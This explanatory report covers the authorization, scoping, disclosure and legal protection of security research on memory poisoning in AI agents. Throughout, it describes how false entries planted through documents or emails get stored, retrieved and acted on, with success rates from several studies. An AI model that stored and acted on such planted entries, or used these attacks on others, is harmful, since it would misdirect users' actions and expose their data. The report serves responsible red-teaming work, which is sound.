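# Rules for security research on AI agent memory: authorization, safety conditions, disclosure and enforcement

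## What is agent memory, and how do researchers test it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. A chatbot can draft a reply to an email, while an agent can also open the inbox, read the message, check the calendar and send the reply. The model only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into tool calls, passes back the results, holds the agent's permissions and manages its memory. A United Nations University report on agent harnesses distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent works) and the platform (the commercial or institutional channel through which people get the agent).

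A language model works from its context window, the text it processes at one time, and by default it keeps none of that text after the session ends. Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and can read in later ones. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides it into facts about the user or the surroundings, records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures that the agent can follow again.

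Agents build these memories partly from web pages, documents and emails that strangers wrote, which creates a security problem. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store a false or hostile entry that affects its later behavior. Researchers test for this weakness by planting such entries. Their experiments need their own rules because a planted memory can affect people who never agreed to the test, and because someone has to tell the companies that can fix the flaw. What those rules should be depends a good deal on how memory works.

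### Writing, retrieving and using a memory

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe agent memory with three operations. Let M be the store of memories. The user's input U has two parts, a query q and any attached material d, such as a document or a web page. A writing function W takes the input and the existing memories and produces new entries, which join the old ones:

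M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later session the user sends a new input, U′. A retrieval function R selects memories from the enlarged store, and the model, G, generates its answer or action y from the new input and the selected memories together:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The attacker in this study controls only the attached material d. He cannot see or edit the store, and he takes no part in the later conversation. For the attack to work, the false entry must enter the store, be retrieved in a later session, and change what the agent does.

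Products write memories in different ways. Pulipaka and colleagues test two designs. In the one they call tool-based, the model writes its own memory by calling a memory tool, as in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the other, a separate memory manager, such as the program Mem0, reads the conversation and selects what to keep. The manager may run after the exchange has finished, so a tester who checks the store too early can miss the entry. Memories can also be written without anyone asking the agent to remember something. Dash and colleagues count four channels: an explicit instruction, a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant, the automatic summary that a harness makes when a conversation grows too long, and the conversion of a finished task into a reusable skill.

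Systems also differ in how they retrieve memories. Some search for the stored entries closest in meaning to the new request, some use another model to select entries, and some place every memory in the context window each time.

### How memory poisoning differs from prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection, an older problem than memory poisoning, hides instructions in a document, web page or message that an agent reads and may follow. The two overlap because injection is often used to plant a false memory. Dash and colleagues point out that an ordinary injection works only when its text is in the model's context, whereas memory poisoning needs one successful write. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give the example of an email that misstates where a user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory may misdirect one invoice, but an agent that has stored the false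 preference may misdirect all the later ones, long after the email has left its context.

Whether a planted memory is more likely to sway an agent on a single task than the original text depends on how well the attacker has prepared that text. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems on 93 sequences of sessions, each sequence within one field of work. With unoptimized attack text, agents carried out the attacker's aim in 21% to 25% of the sessions in which they first met the text and in 8% to 21% of later tasks. With text optimized for each memory system, they did so in 4% to 26% of those first sessions and 9% to 46% of later tasks, and the rate was higher for later tasks on all five systems. In both cases, memory gives the attack repeated chances to succeed. Even with unoptimized text, agents using the memory system A-MEM carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task in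 46% of the sequences.

Defenses against prompt injection also work poorly for agent memory. Many of them look for text that reads like an instruction, and Dash and colleagues found that they only partly protect against false statements that read like ordinary facts.

### What *Hidden in Memory* measured

Pulipaka and colleagues, for example, measured writing, retrieval and use separately. They assembled 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory to plant through it. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, code and patents. The false memory concerned behavior in conversation, such as a preference or a belief, in 500 pairs and actions with tools in the other 200. A write counted as a success only if another language model judged that the stored entry kept the attacker's intended meaning.

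For the later stages, the researchers drew 400 of these goals, 200 of each kind, and opened a new session without the document. They tested behavior goals through conversations of three to six turns, and action goals through tasks in a simulated environment built with the agent software OpenClaw. Half of the follow-up requests related to the subject of the planted memory. Each test began with the false memory already stored, so the researchers could see how even a model that seldom saved false memories would act on one.

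When the model wrote its own memory, the attack planted behavior memories in 99.8% of attempts on GPT-5.5 and 64.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It planted memories aimed at actions less often, in 91.5% and 6.5% of attempts. When a separate manager wrote the memory, the rates for behavior memories fell to 75.0% and 13.6%. An older attack, which the team ran for comparison, reached 4.2% on GPT-5.5 in the setting where the new one reached 99.8%. The 99.8% rate therefore comes from a carefully optimized attack, and a less practised attacker should expect to succeed much less often.

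Retrieval depended almost entirely on whether the later request was related to the memory. Across six models, a memory manager retrieved the planted behavior memories for 90% to 95% of related requests and 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. When the model had a memory in its context and the request was related, the memory influenced the conversation in 42% to 85% of cases and the agent's actions in 60% to 89%.

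The full text of *Hidden in Memory* gives that last range as a share of successful retrievals, but the abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML gives it as a share of successful injections. The paper's definitions support the full text's version, and reading the range as a share of injections would overstate the attack's strength.

### Why a high injection rate is not a high rate of harm

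Take GPT-5.5, behavior memories, and 100 later requests on a related subject. The false memory entered the store in all 100 cases. The memory manager retrieved it in 95. In 58 of those 95, or 61.1%, the model's answers reflected it. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of attacks that worked from start to finish:

1.000 × 0.950 × 0.611 = 0.580, or 58.0%

The other 100 cases used an unrelated request. The memory again entered the store every time, but the manager retrieved it in only 5 cases and the model used it in none, so the success rate was 0%. Across all 200 cases, the injection rate was 100%, but only 58 attacks (29%) worked.

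The same multiplication for other cases, from the results of Pulipaka and colleagues with a memory manager doing the retrieval, shows that the weak link moves:

| Model, type of memory, later request | Written | Retrieved, if written | Used, if retrieved | Start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, behavior, related | 100.0% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.5, behavior, unrelated | 100.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
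| GPT-5.5, action, related | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.5, action, unrelated | 85.0% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, action, related | 3.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 3.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the false memory all three times it retrieved one, but three cases are too few to establish a reliable rate. Across the five models for which the study gives complete rates, attacks on related requests succeeded from start to finish 41.0% to 73.9% of the time for behavior memories and 3.0% to 66.0% for action memories. For unrelated requests, the highest rate was 5.0%. If the agent instead searched its memory by closeness of meaning, the researchers estimate that up to 27.5% of attacks would succeed even on unrelated action requests, because that search returned the planted memory every time.

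An attack can succeed from start to finish in these tests without causing harm, because the judge counted faint influence as well as strong. In a test that placed the memory directly in the context, the judge found some influence in 54 of 200 GPT-5.5 conversations and strong influence in 37. The researchers also supplied the hostile document and the later request themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often a real user would encounter both.

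Other studies also find that attackers can plant memories more reliably than they can make those memories take effect. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) planted memories in personal-assistant agents through email. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, they report an injection rate of about 98% but an activation rate of about 60%, where activation means that the agent retrieved the memory and it took effect. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, four of the five memory systems stored nearly every unoptimized planted memory, yet the attacker's goal appeared in at most 21% of later tasks. When they mixed several fields of work and first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the goal appeared in 0% to 5.3% of tasks. Tests on an empty memory may therefore overstate the danger to someone who has used an assistant for a year.

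Earlier studies assumed the attacker had more access. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed partial access to the memory store and reported an end-to-end success rate of 63%. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) described an attack called MINJA, which uses ordinary queries to an agent whose memory is shared among users. The paper reports success rates of 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack.

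### What makes these experiments hard to contain

A researcher can usually end a test of an ordinary prompt injection by closing the session, but an entry planted in an agent's memory can affect later sessions. Yang and colleagues followed planted entries through sequences of up to 60 sessions and found that, on the memory system Letta, the attacker's aim still appeared in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the planting. They also found that planted content could spread when an agent acted on a false memory and then wrote a new record that repeated the falsehood. Cleaning up can therefore take more than deleting the original entry.

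The effect may also appear when nobody is watching for it. In an account of how it protects memory in its own products, Microsoft describes a hypothetical assistant that processes a shared document without incident. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers dormant instructions from the document. Microsoft notes that such attacks are harder to investigate because the connection to the document is hard to see by then.

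Dong and colleagues assume that all of an agent's users share a single memory bank, a design they describe as common in existing agent frameworks. Under that assumption, any user can plant an entry that the agent later retrieves for someone else. A researcher working from his own account on such a system could therefore change the answers a stranger gets, even if he means no harm.

A working assistant's memory already holds its user's preferences, projects and personal circumstances. An experiment that reads a live memory store to see whether planting a memory worked may expose all of this to the researcher. Microsoft says such information needs the same protection as customer data, and it governs stored memories in Microsoft 365 under the same security and compliance policies as other mailbox data.

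### Permission, products and disclosure

Because of these hazards, this report uses two terms from security testing. Authorization is permission to test a system, given by someone entitled to grant it. Scope is the set of written limits on which systems, accounts, data, techniques and dates a test covers. Date limits are awkward for memory tests because the effects can appear days after a test ends.

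An external vulnerability is a weakness that someone has demonstrated in a product or service that other people use, rather than only in the researcher's own setup. The distinction matters because the harness can determine the result. Pulipaka and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the same 100 cases under three imitations of commercial products. The model stored the false memory in 97% of cases with the setup modeled on OpenAI's, 3% with the one modeled on Anthropic's, and 1% with the one modeled on Google's. Some of these imitations relied on leaked or reconstructed system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, so a rate measured in a laboratory applies primarily to the copy built there.

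To check whether their results carried over to the live websites, the researchers tried 25 attacks on each product, using only attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. They succeeded in planting the false memory 24 times each on ChatGPT and Claude, 22 times on Kimi and 16 times on Gemini, which sometimes reported saving a memory that the researchers could not then find. This is evidence of an external vulnerability, but only at the writing stage, because the figures count successful injections and not later retrieval or use on those sites. The figures are also not comparable with the injection rates above, because the researchers left out attacks that had failed in the laboratory.

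Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw first to those who can fix it, then to the public after an agreed or stated time. Microsoft credits Johann Rehberger and two other researchers with coordinated disclosures and says their reports informed better memory design. Pulipaka and colleagues write that they checked support channels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to share their findings.

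## Who must give permission for a test, and what should the permission say?

An agent with memory is often several systems with several owners. One company may have trained the model, another may run the harness, and a third may host the memory, which may hold facts about people who have no dealings with any of these companies. Security testers, however, are used to asking one owner for permission. For example, HackAgent is an open-source framework for attacking AI systems in tests, and the first item on the checklist in its *Responsible Disclosure & Security Guidelines* is whether the tester has explicit written permission "to test this system".

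### The parties behind one agent

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists five responsible parties: the developers of the model or agent, the deployers who offer it to users, the providers of tools and harnesses, the third parties whose websites and services the agent deals with, and the users. The Forum wants security guidance to match the layers that each party controls. Permission should be divided the same way, since a company can consent to an attack on its own layer but has no authority to consent for the other parties.

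Research on memory adds two parties to that list. One is the memory service, if a separate company hosts the store. That company may keep many customers' memories together. The other is the people whose data is in the store, including the user, everyone who has written to the user, and everyone the user has mentioned. A company's agreement to a test of its software does not mean that these people have agreed.

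Developers' own rules confirm that one party's permission does not replace another's. In its bounty rules as of February 2025, Google warned that vendors or partners operate some Google-branded sites, and added, "We can't authorize you to test these systems on behalf of their owners." Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that third parties run, even those under an Anthropic domain. OpenAI (2026) requires anyone who tests risks from MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, to comply with any third parties' terms.

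### Three settings for a test

The researcher needs the fewest permissions when he builds the agent himself and runs it on his own machines. If he uses a model whose weights he can download, a memory program on his own disk and invented data, he operates every part and has no outside operator to ask. He still has to respect the software licenses, and his university may want to review the plan. Once he connects a real mailbox or a commercial model, he has to consider other parties' permission again.

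A researcher with his own account on a hosted service can use the service and decide what data he puts into it, but the account gives him no right to attack the software. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, forbid users to bypass protective measures or safety mitigations. Permission has to come from the company, through a published testing program or a written agreement. Microsoft grants fairly broad permission in its rules of engagement for security testing. It encourages attempts to break out of the boundaries of its AI systems, including restrictions in the system prompt, as long as testers stay within their own tenant (an organization's separate area in a cloud service) or within assets they have explicit authorization to test.

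Restricting a test to the researcher's own account protects other people only if that account has its own memory. If users share a memory bank, as Dong and colleagues assumed, the operator must give separate permission to test it, and would do better to provide an isolated copy.

The third setting is an agent that someone else has deployed, such as an airline's customer-service agent running on a commercial model. The airline must agree to the test, even if its suppliers have consented. Google states that its bounty program does not authorize tests of Google Cloud customers' applications, although those customers can authorize such tests themselves. Microsoft forbids testing customers' systems without explicit permission.

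The airline's permission is not enough either. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers both the developers who build products with Claude and the people who use those products, so a tester who types a prompt injection into the airline's chat window is a user under that policy, whatever the airline has signed. The airline also has its own reason to involve the model provider. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* made business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including their end users' activity, and required them to hold the permissions for any data they put in. Under terms like these, a deployer is responsible to the provider for any test it allows.

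### Why a local harness is still subject to the provider's terms

A harness on a researcher's laptop often uses a model that runs on the model provider's computers. At each step, the harness sends the provider the context, including the test document and any retrieved memories. In a successful memory-poisoning test of this kind, hostile text usually reaches a provider twice, first when a model reads the document and again when the harness puts the planted entry into a later context.

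Anthropic's policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including developers who call the model from their own software and customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider or reseller. Its rules on computer systems allow security research on systems the researcher owns or operates, such as their own harness, on other systems with the owner's authorization, and within an authorized bounty or disclosure program. Its rules on platform abuse forbid intentionally bypassing the guardrails in Anthropic's products "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and give jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. The exception for research applies only to the rules on computer systems, so researchers who test their own harness still need Anthropic's prior authorization to intentionally bypass those guardrails.

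The scope of that rule is debatable. It refers to instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. A planted memory entry that makes an agent answer in French harms nobody, and a researcher could reasonably say that he bypassed no guardrail. An entry that makes the agent forward private messages, even invented ones, is harder to defend. Because Anthropic's rule names prompt injection, the researcher should describe the test to the company and get a written answer before running it.

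OpenAI's services agreement for business customers, in the version available in June 2025, also forbade bypassing protective measures or safety mitigations. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found that their restrictions varied substantially in how strict and specific they were. It identifies security research as one of the fields where the terms create complications. A study that tests models from several companies has to check each company's terms.

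Anthropic monitors use of its products and may throttle, suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation, so a breach can end an experiment without a lawsuit. A researcher who loses a hosted account partway through a test can no longer delete what he planted. Security researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and Anthropic says that running into a block is not by itself a violation.

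### The conduct rules in Anthropic's bug bounty

A bug bounty is a program in which a company pays outsiders for reports of security flaws. For an outside researcher it is the easiest permission to obtain, since he does not have to negotiate it. Anthropic runs its public bounty through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programs, and the text of May 7, 2026 contains these conduct rules:

- The tester must not perform attacks that would compromise the security or confidentiality of any account other than his own.
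- He must exploit a weakness no further than he minimally needs to in order to prove that it exists.
- He must not download or otherwise retain data that he collects. If he comes across data by accident, he must say so in his report.
- He must open his accounts with his HackerOne email address and add a header containing his HackerOne name to his requests.

A header is a line of information sent with a web request, and this one helps Anthropic's staff investigate and confirm a report. In a memory test, the header accompanies the researcher's requests, but it does not attach to the entry that the agent stores or to an action that the agent takes a week later because of that entry. Staff who find a strange memory in an account therefore need the account's name and the test dates to connect it with the researcher.

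The rules on data are also hard to apply to memory research. Anthropic asks testers to avoid accessing the content of any data stored on its systems, unless the access is inadvertent. The rule is surely meant to protect other people's data, but taken literally, it would stop a researcher from opening his own account's memory to check whether the false entry had arrived. Anthropic also forbids keeping collected data, yet it requires reports with reproducible steps and a working proof of concept, which nobody can write without records. A written scope can resolve this by distinguishing the researcher's own test records, which he may keep, from other people's data.

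Another condition could affect academic researchers: the tester must be working for the "sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability, or an indicator of one, and reporting it to Anthropic. A team that measures success rates for a paper has a further purpose. The condition probably does not exclude such a team, because Anthropic also says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but a team planning hundreds of trials has good reason to ask. It should also ask whether the bounty covers its test at all, because the program is for flaws in infrastructure and code and excludes problems with what the model says.

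OpenAI's rules for its security bounty, as of November 2025, resemble Anthropic's on most points. Testers may interact only with their own accounts unless OpenAI authorizes otherwise, and if a flaw exposes other people's data, they must stop, report it at once and delete every copy. The main difference is that OpenAI tells testers they are authorized to test in compliance with the policy, and that the policy prevails if it conflicts with another relevant agreement. These statements resolve the conflict with the consumer terms that forbid bypassing safeguards. Anthropic's bounty text has no such statement, and Microsoft instead keeps testers subject to the terms under which they bought the service.

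OpenAI's newer bounty for safety problems, opened in March 2026, is closer to memory research because it accepts cases where an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent. SecurityWeek reports that it follows the security bounty's rules and adds several more. One addition, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, is that every victim account must be a test account that the researcher owns.

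### The clauses of a written scope

Bounty rules cover all kinds of flaws, so they contain little about memory. Researchers who negotiate their own permission can ask for terms specific to memory, and those who rely on a bounty can draft the same terms and send them to the program with their questions. Whoever signs for a company must have the authority to bind it, and an employee who just uses the agent seldom does.

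The scope should first identify the **assets and their versions**: the model, the harness, the memory program, the system prompt and each connected tool. Permission to test "the model" is too vague, because the same model can store planted memories almost every time in one harness and almost never in another. If the operator updates any of these parts during the test, both sides need to know whether the permission still holds.

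The **accounts** clause gives the exact name of every account, including the one used to play the attacker. Anthropic forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection or get around guardrails, and a researcher who has declared all their accounts in advance is much less likely to appear to be breaking that rule. Microsoft asked participants in a bounty for its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to put "MSOBB" in the account or tenant name where possible, to mark it as a research account. That bounty required a work or school account, while Microsoft's bounty for the consumer Copilot covers tests with a personal one. Google recommends an account used only for testing, because it cannot guarantee that a tester will get a disabled account back.

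**Memory stores** need a separate clause, because permission to use an account does not establish who else reads from its store. The clause should name the store and specify whether other users share it and whether the researcher may read it, write to it directly, delete from it or restore it from a copy.

The clause on **permitted ways of writing** lists how a false entry may be introduced: through a chat message, a document, an email, a web page, or a direct edit of the store. The channel affects who is exposed, since a hostile document in a private test folder reaches one agent but the same text on a public web page can reach anyone's agent. Anthropic separately forbids using its products to plant content that misrepresents its origin in sources that AI systems draw answers from. Microsoft forbids using its services for phishing or other social engineering against others, so a test email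 should go only to a mailbox the researcher controls.

The permission should include a clause on **actions that a planted entry may trigger**, which ordinary scope documents lack. An agent that acts on a false memory uses permissions it legitimately holds, so a login or an access check may not stop it. The scope should list the tools that may run during later sessions and the recipients they may reach, and the researcher should remove every other tool and credential before planting anything. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits accessing or modifying another person's account with that person's stored credentials without authorization. A planted entry could cause this by accident if the test agent still held a colleague's login.

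For **data**, the simplest rule is to use invented content, and HackAgent tells its users not to test with real user data at all. The clause should still cover accidental access to real data. Microsoft's procedure is a usable model. Testers stop immediately, notify the company's security response center, delete the data, acknowledge the incident in their report and do not share the data.

The **stopping rule** has to define what counts as proof. Microsoft prohibits any action that exploits a discovered vulnerability beyond the initial proof of concept. If a researcher has shown that a false entry enters the memory store, opening a second session to see whether the agent uses it might be part of the proof, or it might already be forbidden. If the researcher needs to show the whole sequence of writing, retrieval and use, the scope should define the proof as that sequence.

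Before testing begins, the permission should also set a maximum number of attempts. OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the behavior is reproducible at least 50% of the time, so one success is not enough, but under the principle of minimum exploitation, testers should avoid making hundreds of attempts. A short run can be enough when an attack is reliable. If an attack worked half the time and the attempts were independent, the chance of six successes in six attempts would be (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%, so six out of six is good evidence that the true rate is above one half. An attack that sometimes fails needs more attempts.

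Finally, the **contacts** clause lists a person at each party who can stop the test or help undo it, and a backup for outside office hours. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a bounty report within three business days, which is reasonable for a report but slow if a planted entry has started to affect someone else. The researcher should also leave a phone number so that an operator who notices odd behavior can ask whether it is part of the test. If these clauses follow a fixed format, software can check some of them.

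### Why the dates must cover retrieval and cleanup

Suppose a permission runs from Monday to Friday. The researcher plants an entry on Thursday, and the agent retrieves it the next Tuesday. If he measures the effect then, he is testing without permission. If he stopped on Friday, the entry is active with nobody monitoring it, and he may not be allowed to log in and delete it.

Such delays are normal in memory poisoning, which makes short testing programs a poor fit. Microsoft's Copilot bounty ran from February 17 to March 18, 2026, so an entry planted in the last week could easily have remained in memory after the bounty ended. Microsoft's general testing rules would still have applied in April, but the program that invited the test would have closed.

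A scope therefore needs three dates: the last day for planting an entry, the last day for sessions that may retrieve it, and the day by which the researcher must finish cleaning up. The retrieval period is best stated in sessions as well as days. Yang and colleagues still saw effects on one memory system after thirty sessions. That many sessions would take about seven months for an assistant that its user opens once a week, but only a day for one that handles thirty requests daily.

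Permission to inspect and delete, but not to plant more entries, should continue past the last date if a check still finds traces, including records the agent wrote for itself based on the planted entry. A researcher who relies on a published policy should save a dated copy and reread the policy before each stage. Anthropic may change its bounty policy at any time and keeps the old terms only for vulnerabilities disclosed before the change, so those terms would not protect a researcher who is still waiting for an entry to take effect.

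### A worked example: an assistant that reads email

Suppose a small company operates a hosted assistant that reads a user's inbox, remembers his preferences and drafts replies. The company rents its model from a large developer and stores the assistant's memories with a specialist service, while a separate provider hosts the user's email. A researcher wants to know whether a false preference in an incoming email can enter the assistant's memory and change a reply it writes in a later session.

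| Party | What it can authorize | What it cannot authorize |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the assistant | Tests of its harness, its settings and the accounts it hosts | Attempts to bypass the model's guardrails; tests of the memory or email companies' systems |
| Model provider | Hostile inputs to its model from a named account | Tests of the operator's harness or of anyone's mailbox |
| Memory service | Planting, reading and deleting entries in a named test store, so far as its own systems are concerned | Use of other customers' memories; tests of the assistant |
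| Email provider | Test messages between named mailboxes on its service | Use of correspondents' private mail; tests of the assistant |
| Researcher, as account holder | Use of the invented mail in his own test mailboxes | Attacks on software that others run |
| People who appear in a real inbox | Use of their own messages and personal details | Use of anyone else's data, or tests of any company's system |

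Some rows do not require a signature. The model provider may already give permission in a published program, and the email provider's ordinary terms may allow harmless messages between two mailboxes that one person owns. The researcher still has to check both and keep a copy of what he relied on. If one company supplies the assistant, the model, the memory and the mail, a single permission can cover the first four rows. Microsoft 365 Copilot in Outlook is close to this arrangement. That permission does not cover the people whose messages are in the inbox. A work inbox also requires the employer's permission, which an employee cannot give by clicking "connect".

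Using invented mail removes the last row and makes the test much safer. The Frontier Model Forum describes an attack in which an email from an unknown sender makes an agent collect sensitive messages and forward them. The attack works only if the agent can read untrusted mail, reach private data and send messages out. The researcher needs the untrusted mail because he is studying its effects, but he can fill the inbox with invented messages and limit outgoing mail to his own address.

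The resulting scope, for a test in late 2026, could read as follows.

| Clause | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Assets and versions | The assistant, model, memory program and mail connector, each with its version on November 2; pause if any of them changes |
| Accounts | One assistant account and two mailboxes, all new and owned by the researcher |
| Memory store | The test account's private store only; the researcher may read it and delete from it |
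| Ways of writing | Email from the second mailbox to the first; no direct edits, no public pages |
| Permitted actions | Drafting replies and sending them to the second mailbox; all other tools off |
| Data | Invented names and messages; on contact with real data, stop, notify the operator and delete |
| Dates | Planting November 2–6; later sessions until November 27, at most 30 per attempt; cleanup by December 11, longer for deletion if traces remain |
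| Stopping rule | Ten attempts at most, or six if all six succeed; stop at once if anything reaches another account |
| Contacts | A named person and a backup at the operator, the model provider and the memory service; the researcher's own telephone number |

If the model provider refuses or never replies, the researcher can ask the operator for a copy of the harness and run it on his own hardware with a local model, a local memory program and simulated mail. He would need the operator's consent to use the harness, but would send nothing to the other companies. He could not present the result as a finding about the hosted assistant.

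## What protects a researcher who acts in good faith?

Researchers who test an agent's memory in good faith still face three risks. A prosecutor may charge them with a computer crime, and a company may sue them or close the account they work from. Different people make these decisions, so protection against one risk may not cover the other two. Permission from every party guards against all three, but permissions have gaps. A planted entry, for example, can reach a system that nobody considered when they signed. Researchers then depend on the law and on any safe harbor the system's owner has published, which is a promise not to take action against good-faith research that meets stated conditions.

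### Computer crime law in the United States

The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. The offense covers at least every computer connected to the internet and carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court read "exceeds authorized access" narrowly. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to search a license-plate database with his valid login, which his department's policy forbade. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because a person does so only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files, folders or databases. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down"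 inquiry and warned that the government's broader reading would make millions of people criminals for breaking an employer's or a website's rules.

On this reading, a researcher who plants a false preference in his own account is unlikely to commit a federal crime, even if the provider's terms forbid the test. Another customer's account is behind a closed gate. A memory bank shared by all users is a harder case, because every user may write to it in the ordinary way. The law firm Akin Gump notes in *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* that the Court did not say how a wrongdoer must get around the gate. Whether a written ban can close a gate is therefore uncertain.

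Federal prosecutors have stricter instructions than the statute requires. The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, revised in May 2022, allows a charge of exceeding authorized access only where code or configuration, rather than a contract, divides the computer into areas. Breaking the terms of a public web service is not enough. A prosecutor should also decline a case if the available evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and intended, good-faith security research. The department's definition has three parts:

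- The researcher accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability.
- He carries out the work in a manner designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- He uses the results primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or services, or of their users.

The policy is only guidance. A defendant cannot enforce it in court, and state prosecutors, who apply their own computer-crime laws, do not have to follow it. When the Department of Justice announced the policy, it said that claiming to do research is not a "free pass" for people acting in bad faith, such as those who look for flaws in order to extort the owner.

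If a company clearly revokes a researcher's authorization, for example in a cease-and-desist letter that he receives and understands, the department treats him as unauthorized from then on. A researcher who gets such a letter while a planted memory entry is still active should not log in again, even to delete the entry. He should tell the company where the entry is and ask it to remove the entry or let him do so.

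The definition also leaves out some AI research. Memory poisoning usually qualifies as a security flaw, but memories that make an agent's advice more biased might not. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research."

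### Civil claims and the refused copyright exemption

The charging policy does not affect civil claims under the CFAA, according to an article on the legal website Mondaq. The statute allows people who suffer "damage" or "loss" from a violation to sue. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and a false entry in someone else's memory store seems to fit. The claimant would still have to prove a violation, which is difficult if the researcher never left his own account. A company can also sue for breach of its terms of service without relying on the CFAA.

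Section 1201 of the copyright law is a separate danger. It forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, and an AI company might argue that its login system or safety filter is such a measure. The Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions every three years. The Library's rule in the Federal Register (2024) renewed an exemption for security research that requires either a lawfully acquired device or authorization from the system's owner or operator. This exemption helps a researcher who runs a harness on their own laptop more than one who tests a hosted service without permission.

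In the same proceeding, researchers asked for a new exemption for "trustworthiness" research on generative AI, meaning research on outputs that are biased, sexually explicit or infringe copyright. Opponents called the request overbroad and premature. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, supported a version of the exemption. The agency thought section 1201 would not apply to most of the research but could apply to certain prompts.

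The Librarian refused the request on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change. A company could still close a researcher's account. *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (IPWatchdog, 2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, who stressed that the refusal was not a judgment on the research itself. The refusal also did not establish that prompt injection violates section 1201. The Librarian agreed with the Register that the subject needs attention from Congress and regulators.

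### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Under the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990, liability depends on permission, and a good motive does not prevent a conviction. Raywood explains in *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums* that a person commits the basic offense if he makes a computer perform any function in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized.

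In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records that in February 2026 the opposition proposed a clause that would have made the government review the need for such a defense within a year. The clause's sponsor withdrew it after assurances from ministers, as the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill* reports. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that the current proposal for a defense was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped for.

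In the European Union, protection depends on the country. Portugal went further than most with a 2025 decree-law, which Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK '26* (2026) summarizes. The law accepts that some good-faith work happens without explicit permission. Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities, must report them immediately, and must avoid harmful actions such as installing malware. They must also respect the integrity of any data they find and delete it within ten days after the flaw is resolved. A memory researcher could meet the deletion deadline fairly easily, but the duty to respect data integrity is harder to meet because planting a false entry changes the stored data. Using a test account with invented contents is the safest way to comply.

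The same article repeats CyberUp's list of countries that have secured legal protection for security professionals, including Belgium, France, Germany, Malta and the United States. The list is too generous, because the American protection is largely a policy for prosecutors, and *Zeit zu handeln*, a statement from Germany's informatics society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, still calls for changes to German law. The society's August 2026 white paper, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink et al., 2026), covers five sections of the criminal code as well as trade-secret and copyright law. Good faith therefore may not protect a researcher in Germany.

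### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbor

Because the law left these gaps, researchers asked the companies for promises. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven developers and found that their existing safe harbors mainly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Research on a model's other failings could breach the terms of service. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, with Midjourney, an image-generation company, doing so most often. They acknowledged that their evidence on researchers' experiences came from informal discussions and was not a representative sample.

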